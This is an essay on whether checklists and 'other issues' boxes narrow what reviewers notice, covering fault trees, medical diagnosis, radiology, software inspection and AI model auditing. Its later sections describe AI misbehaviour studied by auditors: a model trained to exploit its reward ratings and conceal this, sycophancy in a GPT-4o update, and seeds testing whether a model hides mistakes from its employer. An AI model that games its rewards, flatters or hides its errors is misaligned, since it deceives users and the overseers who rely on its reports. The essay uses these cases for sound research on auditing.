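Many checklists and report forms end with a line for "other issues", where reviewers can add problems the list leaves out. The line helps only if they still have those problems in mind. To test whether people do, psychologists have removed items from a list and measured how much more weight people give the last line.

### Fault trees

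The lists in the best-known experiments were fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways something can fail, with the failure at the top and its possible causes on branches below. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reproduces one for a salt mine that stores radioactive waste. The failure is a release of waste into the environment. A meteorite or a volcanic eruption could cause it directly, or groundwater could carry the waste out. The groundwater branch splits into events that could start this, such as accidental drilling or a badly sealed shaft.

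Engineers also use fault trees to calculate risks. Suppose any of three independent faults would stop a pump, and their chances of occurring in a given year are 1, 2 and 3 per cent. The chance that the pump stops that year is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97, or about 5.9 per cent. Engineers who forgot the third fault would get 3.0 per cent, and they couldn't tell from the calculation that a fault was missing.

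A tree can also leave out a connection between faults. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together. If each system had a 1 in 100 chance of failing and the failures were independent, all five would fail together once in 10 billion cases. An engineer who listed all five systems but missed the connection between them could badly underestimate the risk.

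### A car that fails to start

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people judge a fault tree with missing branches. The full tree divided the reasons a car might not start into six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and mischief, and a seventh called "all other problems". Some people saw the full tree and others saw a version without three of the named branches. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch. Both groups read in their instructions that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

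Removing the ignition branch from the fault tree moves ignition faults into "all other problems", so that category's share should grow by the share ignition had. Slovic and colleagues report results for students and for professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience.

| Participants | Branches removed | "All other problems" on the full tree | Share it should have had on the shorter tree | Share it got |
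|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

People assigned most of the missing branches' share of failures to the branches they could still see. Students who saw the full tree blamed the battery for 26 per cent of failures, while those who saw the first of the shorter trees blamed it for 43 per cent.

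The mechanics seem to have been somewhat more sensitive to the omissions than the students, though Slovic and colleagues describe the two groups as almost equally insensitive. Students who saw the first of the shorter trees should have moved 39 percentage points to the last line, but they moved about six. The mechanics should have moved 38 and moved more than 15, which is still less than half of what they should have. With only 13 mechanics on the full tree and 16 on the shorter one, their advantage over the students is uncertain. But the mechanics must have known about the missing causes, because those who saw the full tree attributed a quarter of all failures to the ignition.

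The "correct" shares come from other participants' estimates, and nobody checked them against repair records. The experiment therefore shows that people's judgements depend on the form of the tree, but not which form makes them more accurate. The full tree may have made people exaggerate the faults it named. The experiment also compared only a long list with a short one, so it can't show that a list is worse than no list.

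In a second study, people who saw a shorter tree judged starting failures of every kind to be less likely. A short list may therefore make the whole system look safer, which could partly explain why some auditors with checklists underrated the risk of fraud. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting one branch into two made people think it more important, although adding detail to the branches had little effect. Similarly, a form with four items on privacy and one on deception might make privacy look like the larger problem, even if the designer split privacy up only for convenience.

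### Why the last line gets too little

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations.

The first is availability, the tendency to judge something as likely if examples come easily to mind. A branch labelled "fuel system" makes people think of an empty tank more readily than one labelled "all other problems", which doesn't suggest any particular fault. Russo and Kolzow found that this bias was a broad threat to estimates of likelihood. It may also affect the people who write the lists. Slovic and colleagues cite Kates's study of flood plains, in which managers seemed not to worry about losses greater than those from recent floods. A company that adds a test after each incident, as OpenAI did for sycophancy, could easily prepare only for problems no worse than the last one.

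The second explanation is ambiguity. Some causes could belong to more than one branch, so people may put a missing cause under one of the remaining branches. For example, someone who thinks of a loose wire could count it as a battery fault when the tree has no ignition branch. Russo and Kolzow found that ambiguity adds to the problem whenever a tree's designers can't remove it.

Russo and Kolzow found no support for the third explanation, that participants reasonably gave the unlisted causes a small share because they trusted whoever drew the tree to include all the important ones. They varied how credible the tree's cover story was and could trace none of the underestimation to credibility. A warning that a checklist is incomplete is therefore unlikely to help much. Fischhoff's participants had such a warning, and it didn't make them think of the missing causes.

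In the first experiment of *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but even they did not fully adjust for what was missing.

### Diagnoses that nobody named

Doctors judge incomplete lists whenever they diagnose a patient. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) asked 59 hospital doctors at Stanford about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half the doctors divided 100 per cent among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had three more options: appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

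Doctors with the long list gave the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above" a combined probability of 69 per cent. Doctors with the short list, where "none of the above" covered all of these, gave it only 50 per cent. This shortfall of 19 points is smaller than the mechanics' 23, perhaps because the location of the pain makes appendicitis hard to forget. Gastroenteritis got 31 per cent on the short list and 16 per cent on the long one.

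The long list may have worked partly by reminding some doctors of diseases they had overlooked, but that can't be the whole explanation. Redelmeier and colleagues also asked 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the chance of one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14 per cent for dying in hospital, 26 per cent for surviving that but dying within a year, 55 per cent for living between one and ten years, and 69 per cent for living longer. Exactly one of these must happen, so the chances should add up to 100 per cent, but they came to 164. An expert wouldn't forget that a patient might live for five years, so the physicians seem to have judged each outcome more likely because the question named it and left the alternatives vague.

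The problem disappeared in a second version of the question, which had only two possible outcomes. On average, medical students in Toronto put the chance of surviving the hospital stay at 78 per cent and the chance of dying during it at 21 per cent, a total of 99 per cent. The problem therefore arises when several alternatives share one vague description, as they do under "other issues", and not because people exaggerate whatever they are asked about.

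The last experiment is the most relevant to AI reviews because it measured what people chose to examine. Another 148 medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache who took steroids for lupus. Both versions of the case included a statement that many diagnoses were possible. The short version gave only sinusitis as an example, while the long one added four more serious conditions, including an infection inside the skull and bleeding around the brain. Twenty per cent of the students who read the short version recommended a brain scan, compared with 32 per cent of those who read the long one.

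This result has limits, since some students may have taken the frightening names as a hint from the researchers, and more scans aren't always better for patients. Both groups also saw at least one named diagnosis, so the experiment compared a longer list with a shorter one. Still, the students had the same facts about the patient, and the examples changed what they wanted to look at next. If a form's only examples of bad chatbot behaviour are wrong answers and offensive language, a reviewer may be slower to test for anything else.

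### Improving on an "other issues" box

An empty box at the end of a form is therefore a weak safeguard. It gives reviewers a place to record unlisted problems they have already noticed, which is useful, but it does little to help them think of others.

Redelmeier and colleagues know of no simple way to eliminate the effect. They recommend breaking a broad category into specific possibilities and comparing those with the possibilities already named. In the invented example of the bank's chatbot, two reviewers missed that it gave the wrong deadline to customers who wrote in Spanish. The question "Which languages did you not try?" might well have led them to think of Spanish, but an "other issues" box probably would not have.

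Reviewers could draw more such questions from the failures that Slovic and colleagues collect from other technologies. Experts have overlooked human error, slow cumulative harm, people's reactions to safety measures, and the way a system works as a whole. The DC-10 airliner failed on several early flights because its designers hadn't realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o may have had a similar fault, since each change looked like an improvement on its own.

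However, each question of this kind is another list item that somebody had to think of. A form can also make reviewers write down further problems of their own, but the number it requires matters. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who came up with fewer reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a larger share than people who came up with more. Those who had to produce more found it harder, and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that few other problems existed. In the paper's later experiments, this feeling of difficulty influenced people who knew relatively little about the subject, while more knowledgeable people relied on what they had recalled.

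A form that asks for ten unlisted problems could therefore backfire with an inexperienced reviewer, who thinks of four, struggles with the fifth and concludes that the list was nearly complete. Asking for two or three seems safer. In a review, though, identifying problems matters more than estimating how many the list misses. A reviewer who writes down "long conversations" can test one and may find a fault, even while underestimating how many other problems remain.

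Asking reviewers how confident they are that they have missed nothing is unlikely to be much use. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73 per cent of the time. Experts can be overconfident too. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed, and each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50 per cent chance of including the true height. None of the ranges included it, which would happen about once in 128 attempts if the ranges were well judged and independent. The engineers may all have made the same mistake, and reviewers trained in the same methods may do so too.

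### The gorilla in the lung scan

The experiments so far measured what people thought was likely or what they wanted to examine. Radiologists can miss a large part of the evidence even when it is in front of them.

*Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes the best-known demonstration, by Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013). They asked 24 experienced radiologists to look for lung nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer, in five CT scans. Each scan had 100 to 500 images and an average of ten nodules. In the last scan, the researchers added a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, which faded in and out over five images. Twenty of the 24 radiologists didn't report it. They spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it, and eye-tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it.

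Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something obvious while concentrating on another task. The gorilla was dark and the nodules were bright, so a radiologist searching for small bright spots was primed to ignore a large dark shape. The eye-tracking results also suggest that records of what a reviewer opened are weak evidence of what the reviewer noticed. A log may show that an evaluator spent ten minutes on a transcript, but an evaluator who was counting refusals could have missed the line in which the agent publishes a password.

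The study tested the effect of a search goal, not a checklist, so critics of checklists should be careful when citing it. The radiologists were looking for one kind of thing, but with a 20-item checklist they would look for 20. That might leave them even less attention for a gorilla, or it might lead them to look at parts of the image that a nodule search neglects. The experiment doesn't show which would happen.

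A radiologist also has no professional reason to expect a gorilla in a medical image. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* identifies five papers on the phenomenon in radiology, some of which used unexpected objects that would matter to a patient, such as a large breast mass.

In radiology, an incidental finding is a medically important discovery that the radiologist wasn't primarily looking for. A lung nodule, for example, is an incidental finding when the doctor suspects pneumonia rather than cancer. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* points out that radiologists seldom come across such findings by luck, because they train to detect them and may have search strategies for problems outside the main question. Their ability to notice problems missing from a checklist may therefore depend partly on other lists they have memorized.

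Reporting every incidental finding can also do harm, because many turn out to need no treatment, and mentioning them can lead to worry and unnecessary care. But failing to mention one that turns out to be serious is a common reason for malpractice suits. A reviewer of an AI system faces a milder version of this choice with every odd response, and a form that counts only listed problems makes it easier not to report it.

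### Missing the second finding

In radiology, a reader who has found one abnormality becomes less likely to notice another in the same image. This is usually called "satisfaction of search". *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers* lists earlier studies in images of the chest, the abdomen, the skeleton and patients with multiple injuries. The paper also names two rivals to the explanation implied by the term, which is that the reader is satisfied and stops searching. A checklist would have a different effect under each theory.

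If readers stop too early, a checklist should help because it gives them a reason to keep looking. A radiologist who has found a broken rib still has to answer the items on the heart and lungs.

Under the perceptual set theory, the first discovery makes readers look for more of the same kind. After finding one fracture, they look for other fractures and miss a tumour. A checklist would help if it named tumours, but it could also cause the same problem by telling readers in advance what to look for.

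Under the resource depletion theory, the first discovery uses up attention or memory that the reader needs for the rest of the search. A checklist might then make the search worse, since keeping track of the items also takes attention. This seems more likely when the reader has to look back and forth between the form and the image.

More than one theory could be true, and how much each explains may differ between tasks. An AI evaluator who finds that a chatbot leaks personal data might stop there because the report already has a main finding, or might spend the remaining days looking for more leaks. A compulsory checklist would be a good remedy for stopping early. It would also interrupt the search for more leaks, but that wouldn't help the evaluator find a remaining fault that wasn't on the list.

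*Why we still miss breast cancers*, a review for radiologists who read mammograms, recommends a structured search pattern and a systematic second look to counter satisfaction of search. The recommendation is based on an analysis of errors, illustrated with cases, which is weaker support than a trial. The review also reports that nearly half of all missed breast cancers are visible in hindsight on earlier images. Better searching could therefore catch many of them, though probably fewer than the figure suggests, because the person looking back knows that there was a tumour.

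### Testing a checklist, and when to use it

Radiologists have also run more direct trials, comparing readers who have a checklist or structured report template with readers who have neither. As with the bank's chatbot, a list can raise the total number of findings while narrowing the search, so these trials need a separate count of the abnormalities that aren't on the list.

Template trials also can't distinguish a narrower search of the image from a narrower report if they count only what appears in the report. A radiologist may see an abnormality but leave it out because the template has no field for it. Asking radiologists to mark each abnormality on the image before they open the template would separate the two effects.

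The order of work may matter as much as the list. The experiments on fault trees and diagnoses are a reason to search freely before reading the list, because people give more weight to possibilities they have seen named. Using the list afterwards may also counter satisfaction of search, in which a reader who has already found something stops looking. Three of White and Harding's auditors chose to work in a similar order, consulting an optional checklist near the end, but three are far too few to show that it works.

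Searching freely before using a checklist may help, but this is an inference from how people seem to go wrong, and a trial could contradict it. A free search may fix readers' expectations, so that they treat the later checklist as a formality and answer "no" because it is easy. To test this, researchers could give two groups the same images and the same total time, with one group searching freely first and the other starting with the checklist. They would also need to fix the time for each part. Otherwise, the group that started with the checklist might find fewer unlisted abnormalities simply because it had less time left to search.

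## Software inspections and guided tests of language models

Researchers in software engineering have come closest to counting what reviewers find with and without a checklist. They give people a document or program with known faults and record which ones each person reports. Inspecting software also resembles reviewing an AI system more than reading a medical scan does, because the reviewer looks for mistakes in a technical system that somebody else designed.

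### Three ways to inspect a specification

A specification sets out what a program must do, and companies often have a team inspect it for mistakes. In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) compared three inspection methods in an experiment with 48 graduate students in computer science. Porter and Votta (1998) repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies and published the results under the same main title.

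The reviewers inspected two documents. The first, a 24-page specification for a system that monitors water levels in a steam plant, had 42 known faults. The second, a 31-page description of a car's cruise control, had 26. The faults were already in the original documents or were introduced by accident when the researchers adapted them, which makes them more realistic than planted faults. The documents may also have contained faults that nobody knew about.

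Reviewers worked in teams of three. Each person read the document alone for up to two hours, and the team then met to compile a joint list of faults. The teams used one of three methods:

- Ad hoc reviewers received only a general classification of faults, with eight categories such as missing functionality and inconsistent information.
- Checklist reviewers also received a list of detailed questions taken from industrial checklists, such as whether all interfaces were clearly defined. Everyone had the same list.
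- Scenario reviewers each followed a different procedure for finding one class of fault. The three classes were inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, and missing or ambiguous functions.

Suppose a specification gives the water level in centimetres on one page and compares it with a limit in inches on another. A checklist might include the question "Are the units consistent?", and a reviewer who remembers no conflict could answer "yes". A scenario might require the reviewer to list every quantity, write down its unit wherever it appears and compare the entries. This takes longer, but the reviewer is much less likely to miss the mistake.

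The table shows the average share of the known faults that teams reported.

| Reviewers | Document | Ad hoc | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Water level | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students | Cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals | Water level | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals | Cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

Teams using scenarios did best in every row. Compared with the other two methods combined, scenarios raised the detection rate from 35 to 51 per cent among students and from 21 to 38 per cent among professionals.

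Teams with the checklist did worst in every row. Among students, the difference between checklist and ad hoc teams could easily be chance. Among professionals, ad hoc teams did significantly better in Porter and Votta's analysis, though they conclude only that the checklist was "no more effective". Each professional average comes from just two inspections, so this is thin evidence that the checklist did harm. It is better evidence that a checklist in the style many large companies used gave reviewers little or no help.

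However, the ad hoc reviewers also had a list to work from, the eight categories. The experiment therefore compared a short, general list with a long, detailed one, and it can't show how either compares with having no list.

### Faults outside a reviewer's procedure

The researchers recorded which faults each scenario was designed to find, so their results can be used to test whether scenarios narrow what reviewers notice. According to a University of Maryland page summarising Porter's research, reviewers using scenarios were better at detecting the faults their procedure targeted and no less effective at detecting others. A reviewer who spends two hours tracing data types could easily miss other faults, but perhaps following a procedure made these reviewers read the whole document more closely.

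This is some of the most direct evidence against narrowing in any field, but it has two limits. A finding of "no less effective" can mean that the experiment was too small to detect a loss. Also, most of the faults outside a reviewer's scenario belonged to categories that everyone had seen in the general classification. These were problems that a teammate was looking for or that the classification named in broad terms, rather than problems nobody had imagined.

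Another doubt is whether the teams that used only scenarios had more natural ability. Porter and Votta acknowledge that they can't tell, because their design required teams that began with scenarios to keep using them. The researchers wanted to prevent anyone from carrying the technique over into a later ad hoc inspection.

If scenarios do help, one reason may be that they divide the work. Suppose three reviewers each find eight faults in a document. Together they have found 24 faults if none of their findings overlap, but only eight if they all found the same ones. Reviewers with the same checklist are more likely to find the same faults than reviewers with different procedures.

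Reviewers who divide the work still have to decide what to look for. When the researchers applied the three scenarios themselves after the experiment, they estimated that these covered only about half of the faults the checklist covered. They suspected that every organisation would have to develop its own scenarios.

The experiment also showed that faults found by individual reviewers can be left out of the team's report. At their meetings, the professional teams found on average a further 5.0 per cent of the document's faults, but failed to record 6.7 per cent that a member had already found. Students lost slightly more and gained slightly less. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues talked some reviewers out of their findings and that others forgot or couldn't reconstruct what they had noticed. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when testers' misgivings about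 GPT-4o didn't stop the release. A team reviewing an AI system could avoid some of these losses by keeping each member's list of findings alongside the joint one.

### Replications with different results

Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio repeated the comparison in 1997 in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, using a kit of materials from the original researchers. They found no evidence that scenarios worked better, but confirmed that meetings failed to raise the detection rate. They offer several hypotheses about why their results differed from the original ones and describe difficulties in using the kit with people from a different culture and with different skills.

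The University of Maryland page lists this replication among several described there as consistent with the original findings. The replication's results on meetings do agree with the original, but its results on scenarios hardly do. The advantage of scenarios is therefore less certain than the table suggests, and may depend on training or on how well the procedures suit the document.

Results for ordinary checklists have also varied. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) reviews several earlier comparisons of checklists with ad hoc reading. In one, by Oladele and Adedayo, undergraduates with a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms. Others, including one by Lanubile and Visaggio, found no significant difference. Checklists probably help in some settings, and perhaps help inexperienced reviewers most. But these comparisons counted all faults together,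 so they can't show whether checklists narrow what reviewers examine.

### One comment as a very short list

Most programmers now review each other's work in a shared online tool that shows earlier reviewers' comments. Each comment draws attention to one type of bug, much as a checklist item does. Similarly, a developer's safety report can draw an outside evaluator's attention to particular problems if the evaluator reads it before testing the model.

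Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders*, tested whether a comment pointing out one bug distracts reviewers from others. Their 85 participants, mostly experienced developers, each reviewed one of two pieces of Java code containing three planted bugs, two of one type and one of another. Some participants, chosen at random, saw a comment pointing out one of the two bugs of the same type. The researchers then counted how many participants found the second bug of that type and how many found the bug of the other type.

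In the first piece of code, the comment was about a crash that occurs when another part of the program passes in an empty value. Reviewers seldom check for this because they expect the other part to prevent it. In the second, the comment was about a wrong result in an unusual case, which reviewers normally look for.

| Subject of the comment | Bug to find | Found with the comment | Found without it |
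|---|---|---|---|
| Empty value | Same type | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Empty value | Other type | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Unusual case | Same type | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Unusual case | Other type | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

Most reviewers who saw the comment about empty values found the second bug of that type, while nearly everyone without the comment missed it. The comment about unusual cases made no significant difference, presumably because reviewers were already looking for them. Checklist items may therefore help most when they name something reviewers would otherwise ignore.

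Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments act as reminders and don't reduce the chance of finding other bugs. The first claim is well supported, at least for bugs that reviewers usually neglect, but the evidence for the second is weaker. In both pieces of code, reviewers who saw the comment were less likely to find the other type of bug, as narrowing would predict. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a serious loss. For the first piece of code, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.09 to 2.00, so the comment could have cut the odds of finding the other bug by nine-tenths or doubled them.

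The researchers argue that a larger study would probably find only a trivial effect. But if the true rates were 82 and 67 per cent, the comment would cause about one reviewer in six to miss a bug they would otherwise have found, which might matter a great deal to a company. A study would need well over 100 reviewers per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of that size, and this one had about 20 per group.

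### Naming the subject without listing its parts

Braz and colleagues tested how much of a checklist's benefit comes just from telling people what kind of problem to look for. They had 150 participants review 160 lines of website registration code with two security flaws. The code wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file when a database error occurred. It also protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

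The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group just reviewed the code. Another learned that the researchers were interested in security and read a definition of a vulnerability. The other two groups received the same instructions and a checklist, which had either 22 items or seven items chosen to suit this code. Both lists included an item for each flaw.

| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found the weak protection |
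|---|---|---|
| None about security | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with seven-item checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, the share of flaws found, taking the two flaws together, was 12 per cent among people without instructions to look for security problems and 54 per cent among people with them. This is about four and a half times as high, a very large effect for a short instruction. They report the effect as eight times, which compares the odds, meaning the number of flaws found for each one missed. The checklists had no detectable further effect.

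Reviewers' explanations suggest why. Several people who missed the weak protection said they lacked the knowledge to recognise it. One had considered MD5 during the review and thought it was a good choice. A checklist item about whether the program uses a secure method won't help a reviewer who wrongly believes it does. A few participants also read the checklist only after finishing the review or ignored it, although the software warned them about unanswered items. Others found the checklist useful, including one who read the relevant item, went back to the log and saw the password.

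This experiment did not test whether checklists narrow what reviewers examine, though critics of checklists are sometimes tempted to cite it. The researchers scored only two flaws, both on the lists, and had removed other defects from the code as far as they could. The results therefore don't show whether participants who were looking for security problems became worse at noticing ordinary bugs.

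The researchers asked reviewers who had received no security instructions why they had missed the password in the log. The most common explanation was that they had been concentrating on something else, and one had been trying to improve the code's structure and readability. Reviewers evidently bring their own goals to an open-ended review, and those goals can leave gaps just as a checklist can. OpenAI's testers might have named sycophancy more readily in April 2025 if someone had asked them to watch for flattery.

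### How closely to guide a reviewer

A list can also prescribe the order of the work. The Swiss research magazine Horizons describes a University of Zurich study in which Wurzel Gonçalves gave 70 people simple and complex code to review. They had a guided checklist, a simple one or no aid. The guided checklist didn't make them more efficient on complex code, and those who could find their own way through the code with a simple checklist did better. Wurzel Gonçalves thinks the guided version interfered with people's individual approaches. Her participants had little experience reviewing code, so professionals might respond differently.

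Experts do seem to adapt their approach as they go. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) observed reviewers, recommended by others as excellent, reviewing real code changes. They worked opportunistically, choosing what to read next based on what they had just learned. A fixed sequence could disrupt this, although the study had no group that followed one.

A difference in scope may reconcile these results with Porter and Votta's, whose most prescriptive method did best. A scenario gives a reviewer one class of fault to pursue thoroughly, while a guided checklist leads one person through an entire review. A strict procedure may be easier to follow for a narrow task than for a broad one.

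### A grid of tests for language models

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro et al., 2020) reports the best-known experiment of this kind on language models. It introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software. CheckList is a grid rather than a list of yes-or-no questions. Capabilities, such as handling negation or recognising names, run down the side, and three types of test run across the top. The simplest type checks a basic skill. The second changes the text in a way that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing one city's name with another in a hotel review. The third changes the text in a way that should push the answer in a known direction, such as adding a complaint to the review. The tester fills in the grid by inventing examples.

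The researchers asked 18 people from industry and universities to test a model that judged whether two questions from the website Quora meant the same thing. Each participant had two hours, including instructions. Six worked unaided, six received descriptions of the capabilities, and six received both the descriptions and software for generating many examples from a template. The unaided testers found an average of 2.2 bugs that they considered at least moderately severe, compared with 5.5 for those with only the descriptions and 6.2 for those with both.

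The list of capabilities therefore seems to have provided most of the benefit. Testers who had it also covered more capabilities, between seven and eight each, compared with about three for unaided testers. Some of them wrote tests that the researchers hadn't thought of, so the headings were broad enough to allow new ideas. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, too, naming a broad subject provided most of the benefit of a more detailed aid.

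The groups were tiny, and the testers rated the severity of the bugs they found. The study also didn't separate bugs that fell under the listed capabilities from those that didn't, so a narrowing effect might not show in the totals. Any such effect would have to be fairly small here, because the unaided testers found so few bugs to begin with. Only one of them had experience of the task, so a professional AI evaluator would presumably find more without help.

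In *STAR* (2024), Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave red-teamers different tasks, much as Porter and Votta did with their scenarios, so that testers wouldn't all try the few attacks that come to mind first. Their system generates each tester's instructions by combining elements such as the rule to break, the subject and the group of people the attack should concern. One tester might ask the model for help writing a story and try to elicit stereotypes about older women, while another tries to elicit bad medical advice.

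Weidinger and colleagues report that this gave them better control over where testers looked and improved coverage of the risks at no extra cost. They compared their conversations with those from other red-teaming exercises, so the instructions weren't the only thing that differed. Coverage here also means coverage of a map the researchers drew. If the map leaves out a kind of harm, the system will never generate an instruction to look for it, however evenly it distributes testers across the rest.

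### Automated auditors

AI models now carry out some of this exploration. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, starts from seed instructions, short descriptions of a situation or behaviour to investigate. A user might write, "Test whether the model hides a mistake from its employer." An auditor model then plays the part of the employer, invents documents and tools, and adapts its messages to the target model's replies. A judge model reads the conversation and scores it for various kinds of bad behaviour. Anthropic first used Petri on 14 models, with 111 seed instructions.

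This is much less rigid than a benchmark suite, since the auditor can pursue an odd reply. But people still decide which seeds to write and what the judge should score. If no seed involves a long conversation with a lonely user, the auditor is unlikely to try one. Strange behaviour that fits none of the judge's categories may also go unreported, as in searches of old transcripts.

Automated auditors make it much easier to test for narrowing, because researchers can run the same auditor hundreds of times on models with known faults, changing only its instructions. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic reported that one of its automated auditors found seven of the ten unusual behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. Researchers could give one set of auditors seeds for five of the ten behaviours, ask another set only to find anything worrying,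 and compare how often each set found the other five. The results might not apply to people, but they would apply directly to the growing number of reviews that AI models carry out.

### No direct test on professional AI auditors

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have randomly assigned professional AI auditors to review the same system with or without a checklist, then counted the listed and unlisted problems each group found. There is therefore no direct experimental evidence that checklists narrow or widen AI reviews.

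*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues, describes an experiment fairly close in design to one that would test whether checklists narrow what reviewers examine. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to seek high ratings by exploiting flaws in the programs that rate its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three discovered the hidden objective. The fourth, which could talk to the model but not see its internal workings or training data, did not. The experiment shows that researchers can build a model with a serious hidden fault and measure whether reviewers find it. But there were only four teams, and they differed in their access, not in whether they had a checklist.

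Recruiting enough auditors would be the main difficulty. Suppose 40 per cent of auditors would find an unlisted fault without a checklist and 25 per cent would find it with one. If each auditor examined a model with a single such fault, the researchers would need about 150 auditors in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Only a few dozen organisations do this work, so the researchers may be unable to recruit that many.

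Planting several unlisted faults in each model would reduce the number of auditors needed, since each auditor would provide several results. Ten faults wouldn't reduce it to a tenth, because an auditor who finds one is probably more likely to find the next. The researchers would also have to keep the faults from interfering with one another and vary them enough that a clever auditor couldn't guess the rest after finding two.

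## Whether detailed standards make nursing-home inspectors agree

Even people who worry about what checklists leave out usually assume that checklists make reviewers more consistent, because two inspectors who answer the same detailed questions should reach the same findings. Researchers have tested this in nursing homes, one of the few settings where they have sent two sets of inspectors to the same site to compare their findings.

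In *The Politics of Legalism*, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) compared nursing-home inspections in the United States, which had several hundred detailed requirements, and Australia, which had 31 broad standards. They concluded that Australian inspectors agreed with each other much more often than American inspectors did. This surprised them, because when they began in 1987 they doubted that anyone could rate homes consistently against the Australian standards and were embarrassed to describe those standards to American regulators.

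### 31 standards and more than 500

Legal scholars distinguish rules from standards. A rule specifies what to do in a given situation, for example, to serve food at a certain temperature. A standard sets a result to achieve, such as meals that residents enjoy, and leaves the method open.

Australia introduced its 31 standards in 1987, after governments, nursing-home owners, unions and consumer groups negotiated them. One required staff to respect residents' dignity, and another a "homelike environment". The United States had more than 500 federal requirements by 1986. A reform that year reduced them to 357, but a 1987 law added many more. Some states had two or three times as many of their own, so most American inspectors were supposed to check over a thousand.

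The American list grew because almost everyone wanted it to. Owners complained that inspectors applied vague requirements unfairly, and consumer groups thought such requirements were unenforceable, so lawmakers split each one into two or three narrower ones.

### What the agreement figures count

In Australia, an experienced nurse inspected each of about 50 homes at the same time as the official team of two or three people, without discussing the standards with them. Both sides rated every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". They gave the same rating for "homelike environment" in 88 per cent of homes, and in 94 per cent after comparing notes. The researchers also added up each home's ratings, and the two sides' totals had a reliability coefficient of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. Totals can hide disagreements, though, because two raters who fail a home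 on different standards may still give it the same total. *The Reliability and Validity of Nursing Home Services* (Braithwaite, Braithwaite and colleagues, 1991), the fuller report on this work, found very strong support for the reliability of the standards in general but raised doubts about some of them.

The American studies, which other researchers had carried out in the 1980s, found much less agreement.

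| Place | Homes | Time between inspections | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 20 | About 30 days | Share of all reported violations that both teams reported | 8% |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | Share of all reported violations that both teams reported | 58% |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day | Share of the first team's violations that the second team also reported | 25% |

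These figures leave out every requirement that both teams passed, so agreement looks much lower than it would on the Australian measure. Suppose two American teams each report violations of 20 requirements out of 500, and five of these are the same. Together they have reported 35 different violations, so the overlap is 14 per cent. But both teams passed the other 465 requirements, so their percentage agreement is 470 out of 500, or 94 per cent. That is higher than the Australian figure for "homelike environment" before the two sides compared notes.

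The published percentages are therefore not comparable, but the Australian inspectors probably did agree more. Homes in the Australian study failed to meet 13 of the 31 standards on average. If two raters each mark 13 standards as unmet, and 11 of those are the same, they agree on 27 of the 31 standards, or 87 per cent. Of the 15 standards that at least one rater marked as unmet, both marked 11, or 73 per cent. This rough estimate of overlap is higher than any of the American results, though not far above the 58 per cent from New York and Massachusetts, where both teams were also in the home at the same time.

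Changes between visits may explain some of the disagreement in the other two studies. But they can't easily explain why the second team in Tennessee found twice as many violations as the first, because a home that had just failed an inspection would be more likely to fix problems than to create them.

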